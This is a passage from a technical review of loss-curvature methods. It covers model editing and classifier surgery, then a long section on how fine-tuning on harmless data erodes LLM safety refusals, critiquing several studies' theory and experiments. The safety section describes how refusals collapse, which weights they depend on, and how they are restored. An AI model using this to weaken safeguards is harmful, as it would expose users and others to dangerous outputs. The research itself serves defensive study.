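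The wrong sign comes from a minus sign in their formula, because an average of outer products can never give negative curvature. The error in size may come from how they averaged the gradients. If they averaged over a sequence of $T$ tokens before taking the outer product, the estimate would be roughly $T$ times too small. So the test is stronger evidence against this curvature estimate than against the quadratic formula.

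In the same experiment, Hu and colleagues also rounded one layer at a time. The 16 increases in loss added up to 0.093, compared with 0.100 for rounding all the layers together. They take this difference to mean that layers depend on one another, but the difference is only 7% of the total. Such a small difference is compatible with the large curvature between layers that Granziol and Juarev found in other models, because rounding errors in different layers are nearly independent, so their interactions have both signs and mostly cancel. The interactions may not cancel when an edit pushes several layers toward one goal.

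Researchers disagree about whether the gradient term matters. *First-Order Error Matters* (2025) reports that including it makes compensation more accurate, while *C-PTQ* (2026) found that it brought negligible benefit. The term's importance depends partly on the size of the edit. In Hu and colleagues' data, it accounts for about 1% of the increase in loss when the weights are fully rounded, but about half when they are moved only 1% of the way to their rounded values.

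### Writing facts into flat directions

*CrispEdit*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, adds new facts to a language model by fine-tuning it only along directions that are flat for its general abilities. Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, who developed it, did not want to assume that the model had reached a minimum of the loss. They therefore measured damage with a Bregman divergence, which subtracts the linear part of the change:

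$$D = \ell(f) - \ell(f_0) - \nabla\ell(f_0)^\top(f-f_0).$$

Here $f_0$ and $f$ are the model's outputs before and after the edit. The gradient of $D$ with respect to the weights is zero at the original weights, and the second-order term is exactly $\tfrac12 d^\top Gd$, where $G$ is the Gauss-Newton matrix. For softmax with cross-entropy, $D$ equals the divergence that Tseng and colleagues used for rounding. Keeping $D$ small preserves the model's existing predictions, including the wrong ones.

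The edit has three steps:

1. Run the model on Wikipedia text and compute K-FAC for one MLP matrix in each of five layers.
2. Rank the components by estimated curvature and block the steepest ones, up to a chosen share of the total (70% or 90% in the main tests).
3. Fine-tune on the new facts. At every step, rewrite the gradient in K-FAC's basis, set the blocked components to zero, and convert it back.

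AlphaEdit, an earlier and stricter method, allows only changes that leave a layer's output the same on a set of reference inputs. *Moir* (2026) points out that this uses only the activation half of K-FAC. A change that leaves the layer's output the same cannot affect the predictions, so every direction open to AlphaEdit is also flat in the Gauss-Newton matrix, but a flat direction may still change the layer's output. *BetaEdit* (2026) found that AlphaEdit's edits disturbed old knowledge increasingly over time, because the directions it treats as harmless are only approximately so.

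For the main test, Ikram and colleagues wrote 3,000 facts into Llama-3-8B-Instruct from each of three datasets in turn. Another language model judged whether the edited model's free-form answers were correct. These are the results for ZsRE, a set of factual questions, in percent:

| Method | New facts, question-and-answer prompt | New facts, bare question | General knowledge (MMLU) | Following instructions (IFEval) | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
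|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.1 | 2.9 | 69.5 | 69.3 | 73.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 46.8 | 9.9 | 69.3 | 45.0 | 50.0 |
| Fine-tuning one chosen layer | 69.5 | 25.2 | 69.5 | 70.1 | 75.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1 | 48.1 | 52.7 | 47.7 | 45.5 |
| CrispEdit | 80.5 | 57.4 | 69.5 | 67.9 | 76.0 |

CrispEdit took about four minutes and AlphaEdit more than seven hours. CrispEdit's advantage was less consistent on the other datasets. On bare questions from WikiBigEdit, for example, the model edited with AlphaEdit answered 73.9% correctly and the one edited with CrispEdit 28.4%, though AlphaEdit again damaged general abilities more.

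The conference abstract of *CrispEdit* reports an average loss of general ability below 1%. This fits the Llama results, where the average over five benchmarks fell by 0.1 to 0.8 points, depending on the dataset. But with 200 questions per task, a score near 70% has a standard error of about three points. The losses were larger on a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct. After the ZsRE edits, its average fell by 6.7 points and its instruction-following score fell from 48.3% to 32.8%.

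Blocking the steep directions raised Llama's GSM8K score after editing from 50% to between 72% and 76%, as long as the curvature came from at least 50 text samples. The reported tests did not include blocking an equal number of random components, so it is unclear how much of the benefit depends on choosing the steep ones.

### Whether old facts survive

If deleting flat directions damages recall of rare facts, writing into those directions might too. CrispEdit's success with only a hundred Wikipedia samples makes this more worrying, because so small a sample mentions very few rare facts. The directions behind most rare facts would therefore look flat, and CrispEdit could overwrite them. Scores on the five general benchmarks would hardly change if the model lost a few thousand obscure names.

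Ikram and colleagues measured harm to facts near the edited ones. The CounterFact dataset includes questions about related subjects whose answers should stay the same. When given the correct preceding tokens, the original model scored 89.4% on these questions, compared with 55.2% after CrispEdit, 69.1% after AlphaEdit and 47.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. Protecting the steep directions therefore saved little of this knowledge. The edits may have overwritten it, or the model may be applying new answers too broadly. For example, a model that has just learned that one Paris landmark is in Rome may say that others are there too.

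The version of CrispEdit for successive batches of edits deals with the same problem. After each batch, it adds the K-FAC statistics of the new facts to the statistics for what it already protects, because later edits could otherwise undo earlier ones. Edits could also erase rare facts from pretraining, which get this protection only if the reference text includes them. Testing recall of rare facts, such as the names of company executives, before and after an edit would measure this forgetting directly.

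### Moving a classifier along its outliers

CrispEdit avoids steep directions, but Vigna and Bontemps (2026), in *Hessian Surgery*, moved a trained network along them. Outlier eigenvectors in image classifiers reflect the classes, so the researchers hoped that moving along these eigenvectors would raise accuracy on weak classes. They used a ResNet-50, a standard image network with 23.6 million weights, that they had fine-tuned on the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

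They took the leading eigenvectors from ten Lanczos steps on 128 images. Next, they moved the weights a short way in both directions along each of nine eigenvectors and recorded the change in every class's accuracy on 5,000 test images. From these changes they computed a combination that should help the weak classes without costing any strong class more than one point. They applied it, recomputed the eigenvectors and repeated the process, undoing any step that made things worse. The final accuracies, in percent, come from another 5,000 images:

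| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 68.6 | 76.1 |
| Dog | 69.0 | 74.9 |
| Deer | 85.2 | 81.7 |
| Horse | 90.5 | 84.0 |
| Ship | 93.1 | 90.0 |
| All ten classes | 84.9 | 84.7 |
| Standard deviation between classes | 8.6 | 5.5 |

The edit shifted accuracy between classes without raising overall accuracy. Two common methods of retraining for balance lowered the standard deviation only to 7.8 and 8.0, but they did not use the 5,000 labeled test images to tune each class's accuracy directly. A fairer comparison would use those images to choose a constant for each class to add to the network's output scores. This requires no curvature information. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the edit used 45 outliers and lowered the standard deviation on new images only from 16.3 to 16.0.

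The eigenvectors were imprecise. The main measurement gave eight clear outliers, from 829 down to 20.5, and a ninth value near zero. The ninth value is more likely a measurement error than a weaker outlier predicted by Papyan's theory, which is how Vigna and Bontemps interpret it. Ten steps yield only ten estimates in total, and their own repeated runs, also with ten steps, found nine clear outliers, the smallest between 43 and 56. With 128 images, only about 13 per class, the space of the nine eigenvectors differed by an average angle of 24 degrees from the one computed with 512 images. The method tolerates some of this error because it measures what each direction does before using it.

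As a control, Vigna and Bontemps moved the weights a distance of 2 in a random direction orthogonal to the outliers. No class's accuracy changed by more than 0.2 points. Each step of the edit itself was at most 0.02 long, so moving along the outliers affects the classes far more than moving the same distance in a random direction.

However, comparing steps by their length is a lenient test. By the quadratic formula, a step of 0.02 along the steepest direction raises the loss by ½ × 829 × 0.02², or about 0.17. At the median curvature they report for the bulk, 0.0134, a step would have to be about 5 long to raise the loss as much. They also did not repeat their search, which measures the effect of each direction and combines the most useful ones, on nine random directions.

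Vigna and Bontemps conclude that the information separating the classes is concentrated in nine directions out of 23 million. However, when they fine-tuned the edited network while removing the outlier components from every gradient, accuracy on cats still fell from 76.1% to 71.0%, which counts against this conclusion. They attribute the drop to the outlier directions rotating during training, which would make the removal incomplete. It is equally possible that other directions in the bulk affect the classes, and that one random walk was very unlikely to find them.

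### What a successful edit can establish

In *Neural Thickets* (2026), Gan and Isola added random noise to the weights of large pretrained models, kept the versions that scored highest on a task, and combined their answers by voting. The result was competitive with standard methods of further training. Part of the apparent gain comes from selection. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeated the search on 18 models, keeping the best 20 of 300 random changes, and on GSM8K only a fifth of those still helped on new questions. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) recovered the gains without changing the weights, by adding a fixed random constant to each output score. An edit along curvature directions therefore needs to beat both an equally thorough search over random directions and a simple adjustment of the outputs before its gains can be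 credited to curvature.

Even a very precise edit may be weak evidence of where a behavior resides. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) searched for the best edit at random locations in a language model's internal activations and found that these edits could change the target behavior as effectively as retraining the full model. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) argues that a successful edit at a suggested location does not show that the location was necessary or the best choice.

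An edit can show that a direction matters for a behavior, but the direction may affect other behaviors too. In the ResNet-50, moving along the steepest eigenvector improved accuracy on cats, but it also improved accuracy on frogs and dogs and lowered it on horses and planes, so it is not a "cat" direction. Writing a fact into flat directions shows even less about what they held before. It shows that the model could store the fact there, but only a test of everything else the model had learned could show that those directions were unused.

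## Curvature and the loss of safety behavior after fine-tuning

Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests. Fine-tuning a model afterward for another purpose can unintentionally weaken those refusals, even if the new data contain nothing harmful. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, gave a Llama model with eight billion weights extra safety training until it refused every request in a standard set of harmful prompts. After they fine-tuned it on 100 ordinary instructions with harmless answers, it complied with 60% of those requests.

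Refusal is therefore fragile in that training on unrelated material can destroy it. It also depends much more on some weights than on others. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which changing a particular 3% of a model's weights made its refusals collapse, while changing a random 3% had almost no effect.

Two models could refuse the same requests today and differ widely in how well their refusals survive further training. Curvature could reveal this difference when testing the models' answers cannot. For example, in the two-weight network $f(x)=w_2w_1x$, the points $(1,1)$ and $(10,\tfrac1{10})$ give identical outputs. A small gradient step of size $\eta$ on a new example with input 1 changes the product $w_1w_2$ by $-\eta e\,(w_1^2+w_2^2)$ to first order, where $e$ is the derivative of the new loss with respect to the output. For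 the same $e$, the step changes the outputs about 50 times as much at $(10,\tfrac1{10})$ as at $(1,1)$. The factor $w_1^2+w_2^2$ is also the top curvature eigenvalue on the original example, so in this network higher curvature does mean that the step changes the outputs more.

Springer et al. and Guo's group both argue that curvature explains why language models lose their refusals. They disagree on whether a safety-trained model's refusals depend on steep directions to begin with.

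### A path that bends toward steep directions

Springer and colleagues measure safety by the average log-probability of ideal responses to a set of prompts. They assume that the safety-trained model gives these responses with exactly the right probabilities. Any loss of safety then equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and the changed model's predictions. For a small weight change $d$, the divergence is about $\tfrac12 d^\top F d$, where $F$ is the Fisher matrix for the safety prompts.

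A random change to the weights should do little harm. A step of length $\eta$ in a random direction among $n$ weights raises the loss by $\eta^2\operatorname{tr}F/(2n)$ on average. Suppose a model with a billion weights has ten safety directions with curvature 100 and is flat in all the others. A random step of length 1 raises the loss by $5\times10^{-7}$ on average, while a step of the same length along one of the ten raises it by 50. Fine-tuning damages refusals too often for its updates to be random in this sense.

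The gradient of a harmless task might still start out nearly perpendicular to the steep directions. Springer and colleagues argue that this offers little protection, because the path of training can curve. Let $g$ be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start, $H$ its Hessian, and $P$ the projection onto the top $k$ eigenvectors of $F$. Their argument needs three conditions, which they call the Alignment Instability Condition:

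1. **Concentration.** The top $k$ eigenvalues of $F$ are all at least $\lambda$, and the remaining ones add up to at most a small number $\varepsilon$.
2. **Initial orthogonality.** The gradient has almost no component in the steep directions, so $|Pg|\le\varepsilon$.
3. **Curvature coupling.** The curvature of the fine-tuning loss turns the path toward the steep directions, so $|F^{1/2}PHg|\ge\gamma$ for some positive $\gamma$.

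The derivation treats training as a continuous movement down the slope, with velocity $-g$. The gradient changes as the weights move, and differentiating the velocity gives an acceleration of $Hg$. After a time $t$, the weights have therefore moved by

$$d(t) = -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,Hg + O(t^3).$$

If $g$ has no component at all in the steep directions, the first term vanishes under the projection, leaving $Pd\approx\tfrac{t^2}{2}PHg$. The quadratic formula then gives

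$$\tfrac12\,d^\top F d \;\ge\; \tfrac12\,\big|F^{1/2}Pd\big|^2 \;\approx\; \frac{\gamma^2t^4}{8}.$$

The distance moved into the steep directions grows with the square of time, and the damage grows with the square of that distance, so the damage grows with the fourth power of time.

A model with two weights illustrates the mechanism. It starts at the origin with the fine-tuning loss $L=-w_1-2w_1w_2$, and its loss of safety is $\tfrac12w_2^2$. The initial gradient is $(-1,0)$, so training at first moves only $w_1$, which has no effect on safety. Once $w_1$ is positive, the slope along $w_2$ is $-2w_1$, so training also increases $w_2$. For small $t$ the weights are about $(t,t^2)$ and the loss of safety is about $t^4/2$, as the formula predicts for $\gamma=2$.

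Under this law, training for twice as long does 16 times the damage, which is how Springer and colleagues explain why refusals seem to collapse suddenly. But $t^4$ is very small at first. If the gradient directly overlapped the steep directions, the damage would grow as $t^2$ and, with equal coefficients, would be 100 times as large at $t=0.1$. The law therefore describes safety behavior that degrades slowly at first and then faster, and it matters only if the initial overlap is very close to zero.

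### A gap in the proof

The error in the quadratic formula can be as large as a constant times $|d|^3$. Condition 2 keeps the gradient out of the steep directions but does not slow the weights' movement along the gradient. The distance $|d|$ therefore grows like $t$, and the error can be of order $t^3$. At $t=0.01$, $t^3$ is a hundred times as large as $t^4$. The proof subtracts a remainder of order $t^3$ from the fourth-power term, so it does not establish its conclusion that the result still grows at least as fast as $t^4$.

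The appendix extends the theorem in two ways without closing this gap. One extension lets the steep directions rotate as the weights move, but its proof drops the same $t^3$ term. The other weakens the assumption that the safety-trained model is ideal and explicitly includes the cubic error in the new assumption.

A small change to the two-weight example shows that the three conditions are not enough for the law to hold. Suppose the fine-tuning loss, and therefore the path, stays the same, but the loss of safety is $\tfrac12(w_2-w_1^2)^2$. The Fisher matrix at the origin is unchanged, so all three conditions hold with the same $\gamma$. But the path, approximately $(t,t^2)$, stays close to the parabola $w_2=w_1^2$, where the loss of safety is zero. An exact solution gives a loss of safety of about $t^8/2$. At $t=0.1$ the law predicts $5\times10^{-5}$, while the true value is $5\times10^{-9}$.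 The path still bends toward the direction that was steep at the start, but the steep direction changes along the path.

The appendix's extension to rotating directions would exclude this example, because it requires $\gamma$ to be larger than a constant $\rho$ that depends on how fast the directions rotate. (Its own inequality requires $\gamma > 2\rho$.) The law may well hold under stronger conditions of this kind, but the published argument doesn't prove it. If the Fisher curvature along $g$ is exactly zero, the cubic term along $g$ must vanish too, since otherwise the divergence would be negative on one side. The remaining cubic terms combine $g$ with the acceleration and are of order $t^4$, and slow enough rotation would probably keep them from canceling the main term.

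### The overlap score

Springer and colleagues also ran experiments on two small chat models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B. They fine-tuned each on seven datasets, both by changing all the weights and with low-rank adapters (LoRA), which leave the original weights alone and train a small correction to each matrix. Another language model then rated the answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). The table gives the range of average ratings for each kind of data:

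| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, all weights | Llama, all weights | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Three ordinary tasks | 2.15–3.42 | 1.38–1.77 | 2.07–3.63 | 1.10–1.31 |
| Three sets known to weaken safety without openly harmful requests | 3.68–3.86 | 3.65–3.82 | 3.15–3.94 | 1.18–4.71 |
| One openly harmful set | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

They conclude that all fine-tuning made the models more harmful, but fine-tuning Llama with LoRA on two of the ordinary tasks left its harmfulness score at 1.10, slightly lower than before.

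To predict the damage from curvature, they computed the gradients $g_i$ of 100 safe responses and compared them with the total weight change $d$ from each fine-tuning run. A random projection compressed the gradients and the weight changes for each weight matrix to 4,096 numbers. The overlap score is the average squared inner product,

$$\text{overlap} = \frac1{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}(\hat g_i\cdot\hat d)^2,$$

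where the hats mark the compressed vectors. Apart from the compression and a factor of ½, this is the quadratic formula for the loss of safety, with the empirical Fisher in place of $F$.

When Springer and colleagues trained all the weights, the score mostly separated the datasets as they had hoped. Bad medical advice and risky financial advice scored about the same as the openly harmful set, and the three ordinary tasks scored substantially lower. The exception was a set of 100 instructions that earlier researchers had selected because it weakens refusals. Its score was not clearly higher than those of the ordinary tasks, although training on it raised the harmfulness ratings of both models to about 3.7. They suggest that noise from the projection or the variety of the instructions may explain this. A low score is also not strong evidence that a dataset is safe, since training on school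 mathematics, one of the ordinary tasks, brought Qwen's harmfulness rating to 3.42.

With LoRA, the score did not clearly track harmfulness on either model. Springer and colleagues suspect that the adapters add new dominant directions to the weight matrices, so the original model's Fisher matrix is no longer a good guide.

A simpler explanation of the successes is that the score measures how far the weights moved. Doubling the length of $d$ quadruples the score, whatever its direction. The compression strengthens this dependence on length by adding noise of about $|g_i|^2|d|^2/4096$ to each squared inner product. If a gradient and a weight change have a true cosine of 0.001, the noise is about 240 times as large as the true squared inner product. Dividing the score by $|d|^2$, or comparing it with a score computed from ordinary text, would show whether the safety directions add any information.

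Springer and colleagues recommend the score for judging risk before deployment and say that it requires only the fine-tuning data and a Fisher matrix computed in advance. But the formula contains $d$, which is known only after fine-tuning. The score therefore cannot screen a dataset before training, though it can replace a test with harmful prompts afterward.

They did not measure the third condition, which distinguishes their theory from a simple overlap, because they thought it would take too much computation. That seems too pessimistic. Computing $Hg$ takes only one Hessian-vector product. If the Fisher matrix is built from 100 gradients, its top eigenvectors can be computed from a 100-by-100 table of inner products, and $\gamma$ then requires only inner products with $Hg$. Without this measurement, a high overlap score could come from a training path that bent into the steep directions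 or from one that pointed there from the start. Measuring the loss of safety at several times during training would help distinguish the two, since doubling a short training time should multiply the loss of safety by 16 in the first case and by 4 in the second.

### What a hundred samples can show

Springer and colleagues say the steep drop in their eigenvalues confirms the first condition. Each example adds one outer product to the empirical Fisher, so a matrix built from 100 examples has at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues. At least 3,996 of the 4,096 eigenvalues of each compressed matrix are therefore zero, whatever the model has learned.

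Their theory doesn't require such a low rank. They prove that if the gradients at a layer's outputs span only $r$ dimensions, the rank of the layer's Fisher matrix is at most $r$ times the layer's width. For $r=10$ and a width of 2,000, the rank could be as high as 20,000, which a sample of 100 couldn't confirm or rule out.

A sharp drop within the first 100 eigenvalues would be informative about those examples. Researchers would still need to compute the same spectrum for ordinary text, because a few large eigenvalues are common in neural networks. Repeating the measurement with 1,000 examples would show whether the leading directions keep their share of the total.

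### Safety curvature before and after training

Guo and colleagues compared empirical Fisher matrices computed from 100 harmful prompts paired with refusals to matrices computed from 100 science questions paired with correct answers. The limit on rank applies equally to both sets, so it cannot explain a difference between them.

They followed their Llama model through three stages: a baseline, apparently the chat model as released; the same model after extra safety training on about 10,000 harmful prompts with refusals; and that model after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. For the science questions, they used a parallel series with science training in place of safety training. The first three rows of the table describe the baseline, and the last describes the effect of the 100 harmless examples:

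| | Refusals | Science answers |
|---|---|---|
| Top eigenvalue's share of the largest 64 | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| Top five eigenvalues' share of the largest 64 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Top eigenvalue's share, next-to-last layer | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| Change in the top eigenvalue of the last layer's MLP output matrix | 11.2 times | 1.2 times |

Safety curvature was more concentrated than science curvature. Extra safety training then lowered the top safety eigenvalue about a hundredfold in most layers. Fine-tuning on harmless examples lowered it further in the middle layers but raised it in the last ones. The researchers think the model still detects harmful requests, but that this fine-tuning steepens and disrupts the narrow pathway near the output that turns detection into refusal.

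The concentration could also come from the wording of the responses. Refusals tend to be alike, while answers to science questions differ, so the gradients for refusals should point in more similar directions. If 100 gradients have equal length and every pair has cosine $c$, the top eigenvalue's share of the largest 64 is

$$\frac{c+(1-c)/100}{c+0.64\,(1-c)}.$$

A cosine similarity of 0.37 gives 0.49, and one of 0.18 gives 0.27, so a moderate difference in similarity would produce both figures even if the model stored refusals the same way as everything else. Pairing 100 harmless questions with one stock reply would be a useful control.

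### Flat because the model fits

The 100 safety examples came from the same set that Guo and colleagues used for the extra safety training, so the model had already been trained to give these refusals to these prompts. This matters because the empirical Fisher tends to shrink as a model fits its labels.

In a choice between two tokens, where $p$ is the probability of the given one, the effect can be large:

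| Stage (illustrative probabilities) | $p$ | Empirical Fisher, $(1-p)^2$ | True Fisher, $p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.80 | 0.0400 | 0.160 |
| After safety training | 0.98 | 0.0004 | 0.020 |
| After harmless fine-tuning | 0.933 | 0.0045 | 0.063 |

These probabilities are invented, but they show that a small change in probability can change the Fisher values a lot. Raising the probability from 80% to 98% reduces the empirical Fisher a hundredfold but the true Fisher only about eightfold. A fall back to 93.3% then raises the empirical value about 11 times and the true one about three times. *Dead Directions* (2026), a work on the geometry of trained networks, warns more generally that a matrix built from loss gradients collapses across its whole spectrum once the model fits its data well.

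Good fit cannot explain all of the results. A smaller output error scales down the gradients in every layer, but harmless fine-tuning lowered curvature in the middle layers and raised it in the last ones, so something about the late layers did change. However, the contrast between 11.2 and 1.2 may partly repeat what the behavioral tests had already shown. The refusals deteriorated far more than the science answers, whose accuracy fell from 90.9% to 77.4%, so errors and gradients should also have grown more on the refusals.

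The timing is also a problem for the causal account. The 11.2-fold rise appeared in a model that had already stopped refusing, and it may be a result of that change, because a model that is less likely to refuse has larger gradients on refusals. The rise could serve as a warning only if it came before the behavior changed.

Curvature alone doesn't explain the loss of safety behavior either. If the last layer's curvature first fell about a hundredfold, as it did in most layers, an 11.2-fold rise would bring it back to only about a ninth of the baseline's. Yet the fine-tuned model complied with 60% of the harmful prompts, compared with 6% for the baseline.

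### Activation patching and recovery

Guo and colleagues looked for causal evidence in the model's activations. They defined the refusal margin as the difference between the score of the strongest token that would begin a refusal and that of the strongest token that would begin a compliant answer. To measure this margin at earlier layers, they applied the model's final output step to the intermediate states. After harmless fine-tuning, the refusal scores still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance scores rose earlier and ended higher. This supports the idea that the model still has the information it needs to refuse.

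Guo and colleagues then used activation patching, which copies an internal state from one model into another while both process the same prompt. Copying the state after the last layer from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the refusal margin at the first word of the answer. Copying in the other direction made the margin negative. They conclude that the final layer is the main cause of the change in behavior.

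This conclusion does not follow, because the design nearly guarantees the result. The state after the last layer passes only through a normalization and the unembedding before it becomes token scores. Copying it therefore copies almost the whole prediction, regardless of which layers fine-tuning altered. The missing 3.1% presumably comes from changes to the normalization and unembedding weights. A better test would copy only the weights of the last MLP output matrix from one model to the other and check whether the refusals return.

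*RefusalGuard* (2026), which tracks the internal directions involved in refusal, found the largest drift and the strongest degradation earlier, in the middle-to-late layers. The two results are compatible if a change that begins in those layers grows on its way to the output, but they suggest that the last layer is not the only one involved.

The recovery experiments are more convincing. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples were enough to return compliance with harmful prompts to zero, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Making the model begin its answer with an apology reduced compliance from 60% to 2% without changing any weights. In a second version of the model, trained on only 256 safety examples, the same opening reduced compliance from 86% to 35%.

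These results fit the view that harmless fine-tuning overrides refusals without erasing what they depend on. The apology is weaker evidence than the ten examples, because text that begins with "I'm sorry" usually continues as a refusal, even if the model hasn't identified the request as harmful. The retrained models might also have learned to refuse too often. Guo and colleagues checked the models' scores on general benchmarks, but a model can do well on multiple-choice questions and still refuse harmless requests in conversation.

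The paper's claim that general ability suffers only mildly fits Qwen2.5-7B better than Llama. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on 100 harmless examples raised compliance from zero to 68% and lowered its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, from 73.7% to 68.7%. The Llama model's score fell from 63.1% to 47.2%. Since guessing gives 25%, Llama lost about 40% of its score above chance. Llama is also the model whose curvature the paper measured, and such broad damage makes it less likely that fine-tuning affected only the refusal pathway.

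### Whether safety is steep or flat

Distinguishing the shape of a spectrum from its size resolves part of the disagreement between the two groups. Eigenvalues of 100, 1 and 1 are 100 times larger than eigenvalues of 1, 0.01 and 0.01, but equally concentrated. Springer and colleagues showed that a few directions hold much of the curvature they measured in a safety-trained model, but they did not compare that model with its version before safety training. Guo and colleagues found both concentrated curvature and a large fall in its absolute size.

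The absolute size of the curvature still matters because the theory predicts damage proportional to it. If safety training really lowered the curvature a hundredfold, the same weight change should do a hundredth of the damage, and the coefficient $\gamma^2$ in the fourth-power law should shrink by the same factor, making refusals far more resistant to fine-tuning.

They did not. These are the shares of harmful prompts that each model answered after fine-tuning on the same kind of 100 harmless examples:

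| Extra safety training beforehand | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 64% |
| 256 examples | 86% | 72% |
| About 10,000 examples | 60% | 68% |

The 10,000 examples helped Llama a little and Qwen not at all, and the smaller set made both models worse. The fall in measured curvature therefore gave far less protection than the quadratic formula predicts. This suggests that much of the flattening came from good fit, or that fine-tuning moved the weights too far for curvature at the starting point to matter.

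A cleaner measurement would sample each model's own responses to new harmful prompts, so that it estimates the true Fisher matrix. To test whether the hundredfold fall is real, researchers could compute the matrix's top eigenvalues before safety training, after safety training and after harmless fine-tuning, using several sample sizes at each stage.

Training methods that limit sharpness offer some indirect evidence. Guo and colleagues tried LoRA and ASAM, a method that steers training toward flat regions, on the Llama model with the most safety training:

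| Fine-tuning method | Compliance, 100 examples | Compliance, 5,000 examples | MMLU, 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60% | 68% | 47% |
| ASAM | 42% | 49% | 53% |
| LoRA | 11% | 31% | 65% |

The proposed explanation for the preserved refusals is lower sharpness near the output. But the method designed to reduce sharpness preserved refusals less well than LoRA, which does not target sharpness. The methods that preserved refusals best also preserved general knowledge best, so they may have worked by changing the model less.

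Robustness to one kind of disturbance also doesn't always carry over to another. *Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning* reports that Vaccine, a defense that perturbs a model's internal states during training to make it more robust, can make safety worse when the data is harmless. Without harmful examples, the perturbations follow the slope of the ordinary task's loss, and compliance with harmful requests reached 99% in one test.

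### Predicting the damage over longer distances

The quadratic formula may predict damage well even if neither account of steepness is right. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Batra, Karuturi and colleagues) used $\tfrac12d^\top Fd$ to predict the loss of safety behavior in an eight-billion-weight Llama model on 30 tasks. The predictions explained 99.1% of the variation in the measured loss. This result is stronger than the overlap score's, although a few tasks with very large losses can dominate such a figure. It is also weak evidence about location, because the formula can be accurate whether the curvature lies in ten directions or ten million.

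Batra and colleagues derive a quadratic law for how safety erodes over a sequence of updates, whereas Springer and colleagues have a fourth-power law. Both can hold, but under different conditions. If every update moves the weights equally far in the same steep direction, the total distance grows in proportion to the number of updates, and the damage grows with the square of that number. The fourth-power law requires a path that initially has no component in the steep directions.

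Other researchers find that safety fails abruptly at some distance from the starting point, which local curvature cannot predict. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes the "safety basin" that Peng and colleagues introduced in 2024. They moved a model's weights along chosen directions and found that it stayed safe within a region but suddenly became unsafe outside it. Models with larger basins needed more harmful data before their safety broke down. The loss $w^{10}$ illustrates how a flat region can end abruptly. It has zero curvature at the origin and is only about 0.001 at $w=0.5$, but it reaches 1 at $w=1$ and 1,024 at $w=2$. To measure a basin's width, researchers must test the model at many distances, which takes more work than computing a Fisher matrix at one point but does not rely on a local approximation.

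According to *AsFT* (2025), the basin is wide along the direction in which safety training moved the weights and narrow along directions associated with harmful behavior. Subtracting the weights before safety training from those after it would therefore be a poor way to find the directions along which safety is most easily lost.

### Searching for directions specific to safety

In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that fine-tuning hardly changes the loss surface for harmful content. They plotted the loss of a Llama model with eight billion weights over a grid of small moves along two weight directions, before and after fine-tuning. The pattern of curvature on the grid changed by 1.46% for harmful content and by 20.37% for general text. They conclude that fine-tuning shifts safety behavior to less influential parts of the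 weights without erasing it.

The evidence for this is weak. Each plot covers two directions out of billions and averages over 32 examples. The comparison uses a correlation, which stays at 1 if the curvature doubles everywhere, so it would not detect the kind of change that Guo and colleagues reported. The harmful content comes from a collection of requests, and if the loss covers their wording, a stable surface could mean only that the model predicts that wording as well as before, whether or not it refuses.

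Their repair method worked well, although the evidence behind it is weaker. It raises the loss on harmful examples while using a curvature estimate to avoid directions that matter for the user's task. It reduced harmful responses to 3.0% on Llama-3.1-8B and 1.5% on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 8.1% and 3.4% for the best of three earlier methods on each model. Because the method uses curvature mainly to identify directions the repair should avoid, these results support using curvature to protect a task, as *CrispEdit* did, more than they support any claim about where refusals are stored.

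The most direct search for weight directions specific to safety found none. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) studied weight changes instead of curvature in five Llama and Qwen models. They took the difference between each model's weights before and after safety training and used singular value decomposition to find its leading directions. They then fine-tuned the models on mathematics problems or harmful examples and kept only the part of the update that lay along those directions.

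Updates from the mathematics problems improved mathematics more along the leading directions than along random ones, and updates from the harmful examples likewise increased harmfulness more. In another test, Ponkshe and colleagues mixed harmful examples into the mathematics data and removed the leading directions from the resulting update. Harmfulness fell about as fast as it did when they removed random directions, while mathematical ability fell faster. Of the three kinds of update they compared, those from safety training and harmful training were never the most similar pair.

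Ponkshe and colleagues interpret the leading directions as ones along which any update has a large effect. A steep Fisher direction computed from refusals could be of the same kind, and neither the overlap score nor the 11.2-fold rise rules this out. The overlap score was never compared with one computed from ordinary text. Guo and colleagues compared how much curvature changed for refusals and for science questions, but did not test whether the two sets share their steepest directions. Both groups could check this by using the gradients they already have to measure how much of the curvature for ordinary answers lies along the top directions for refusals.
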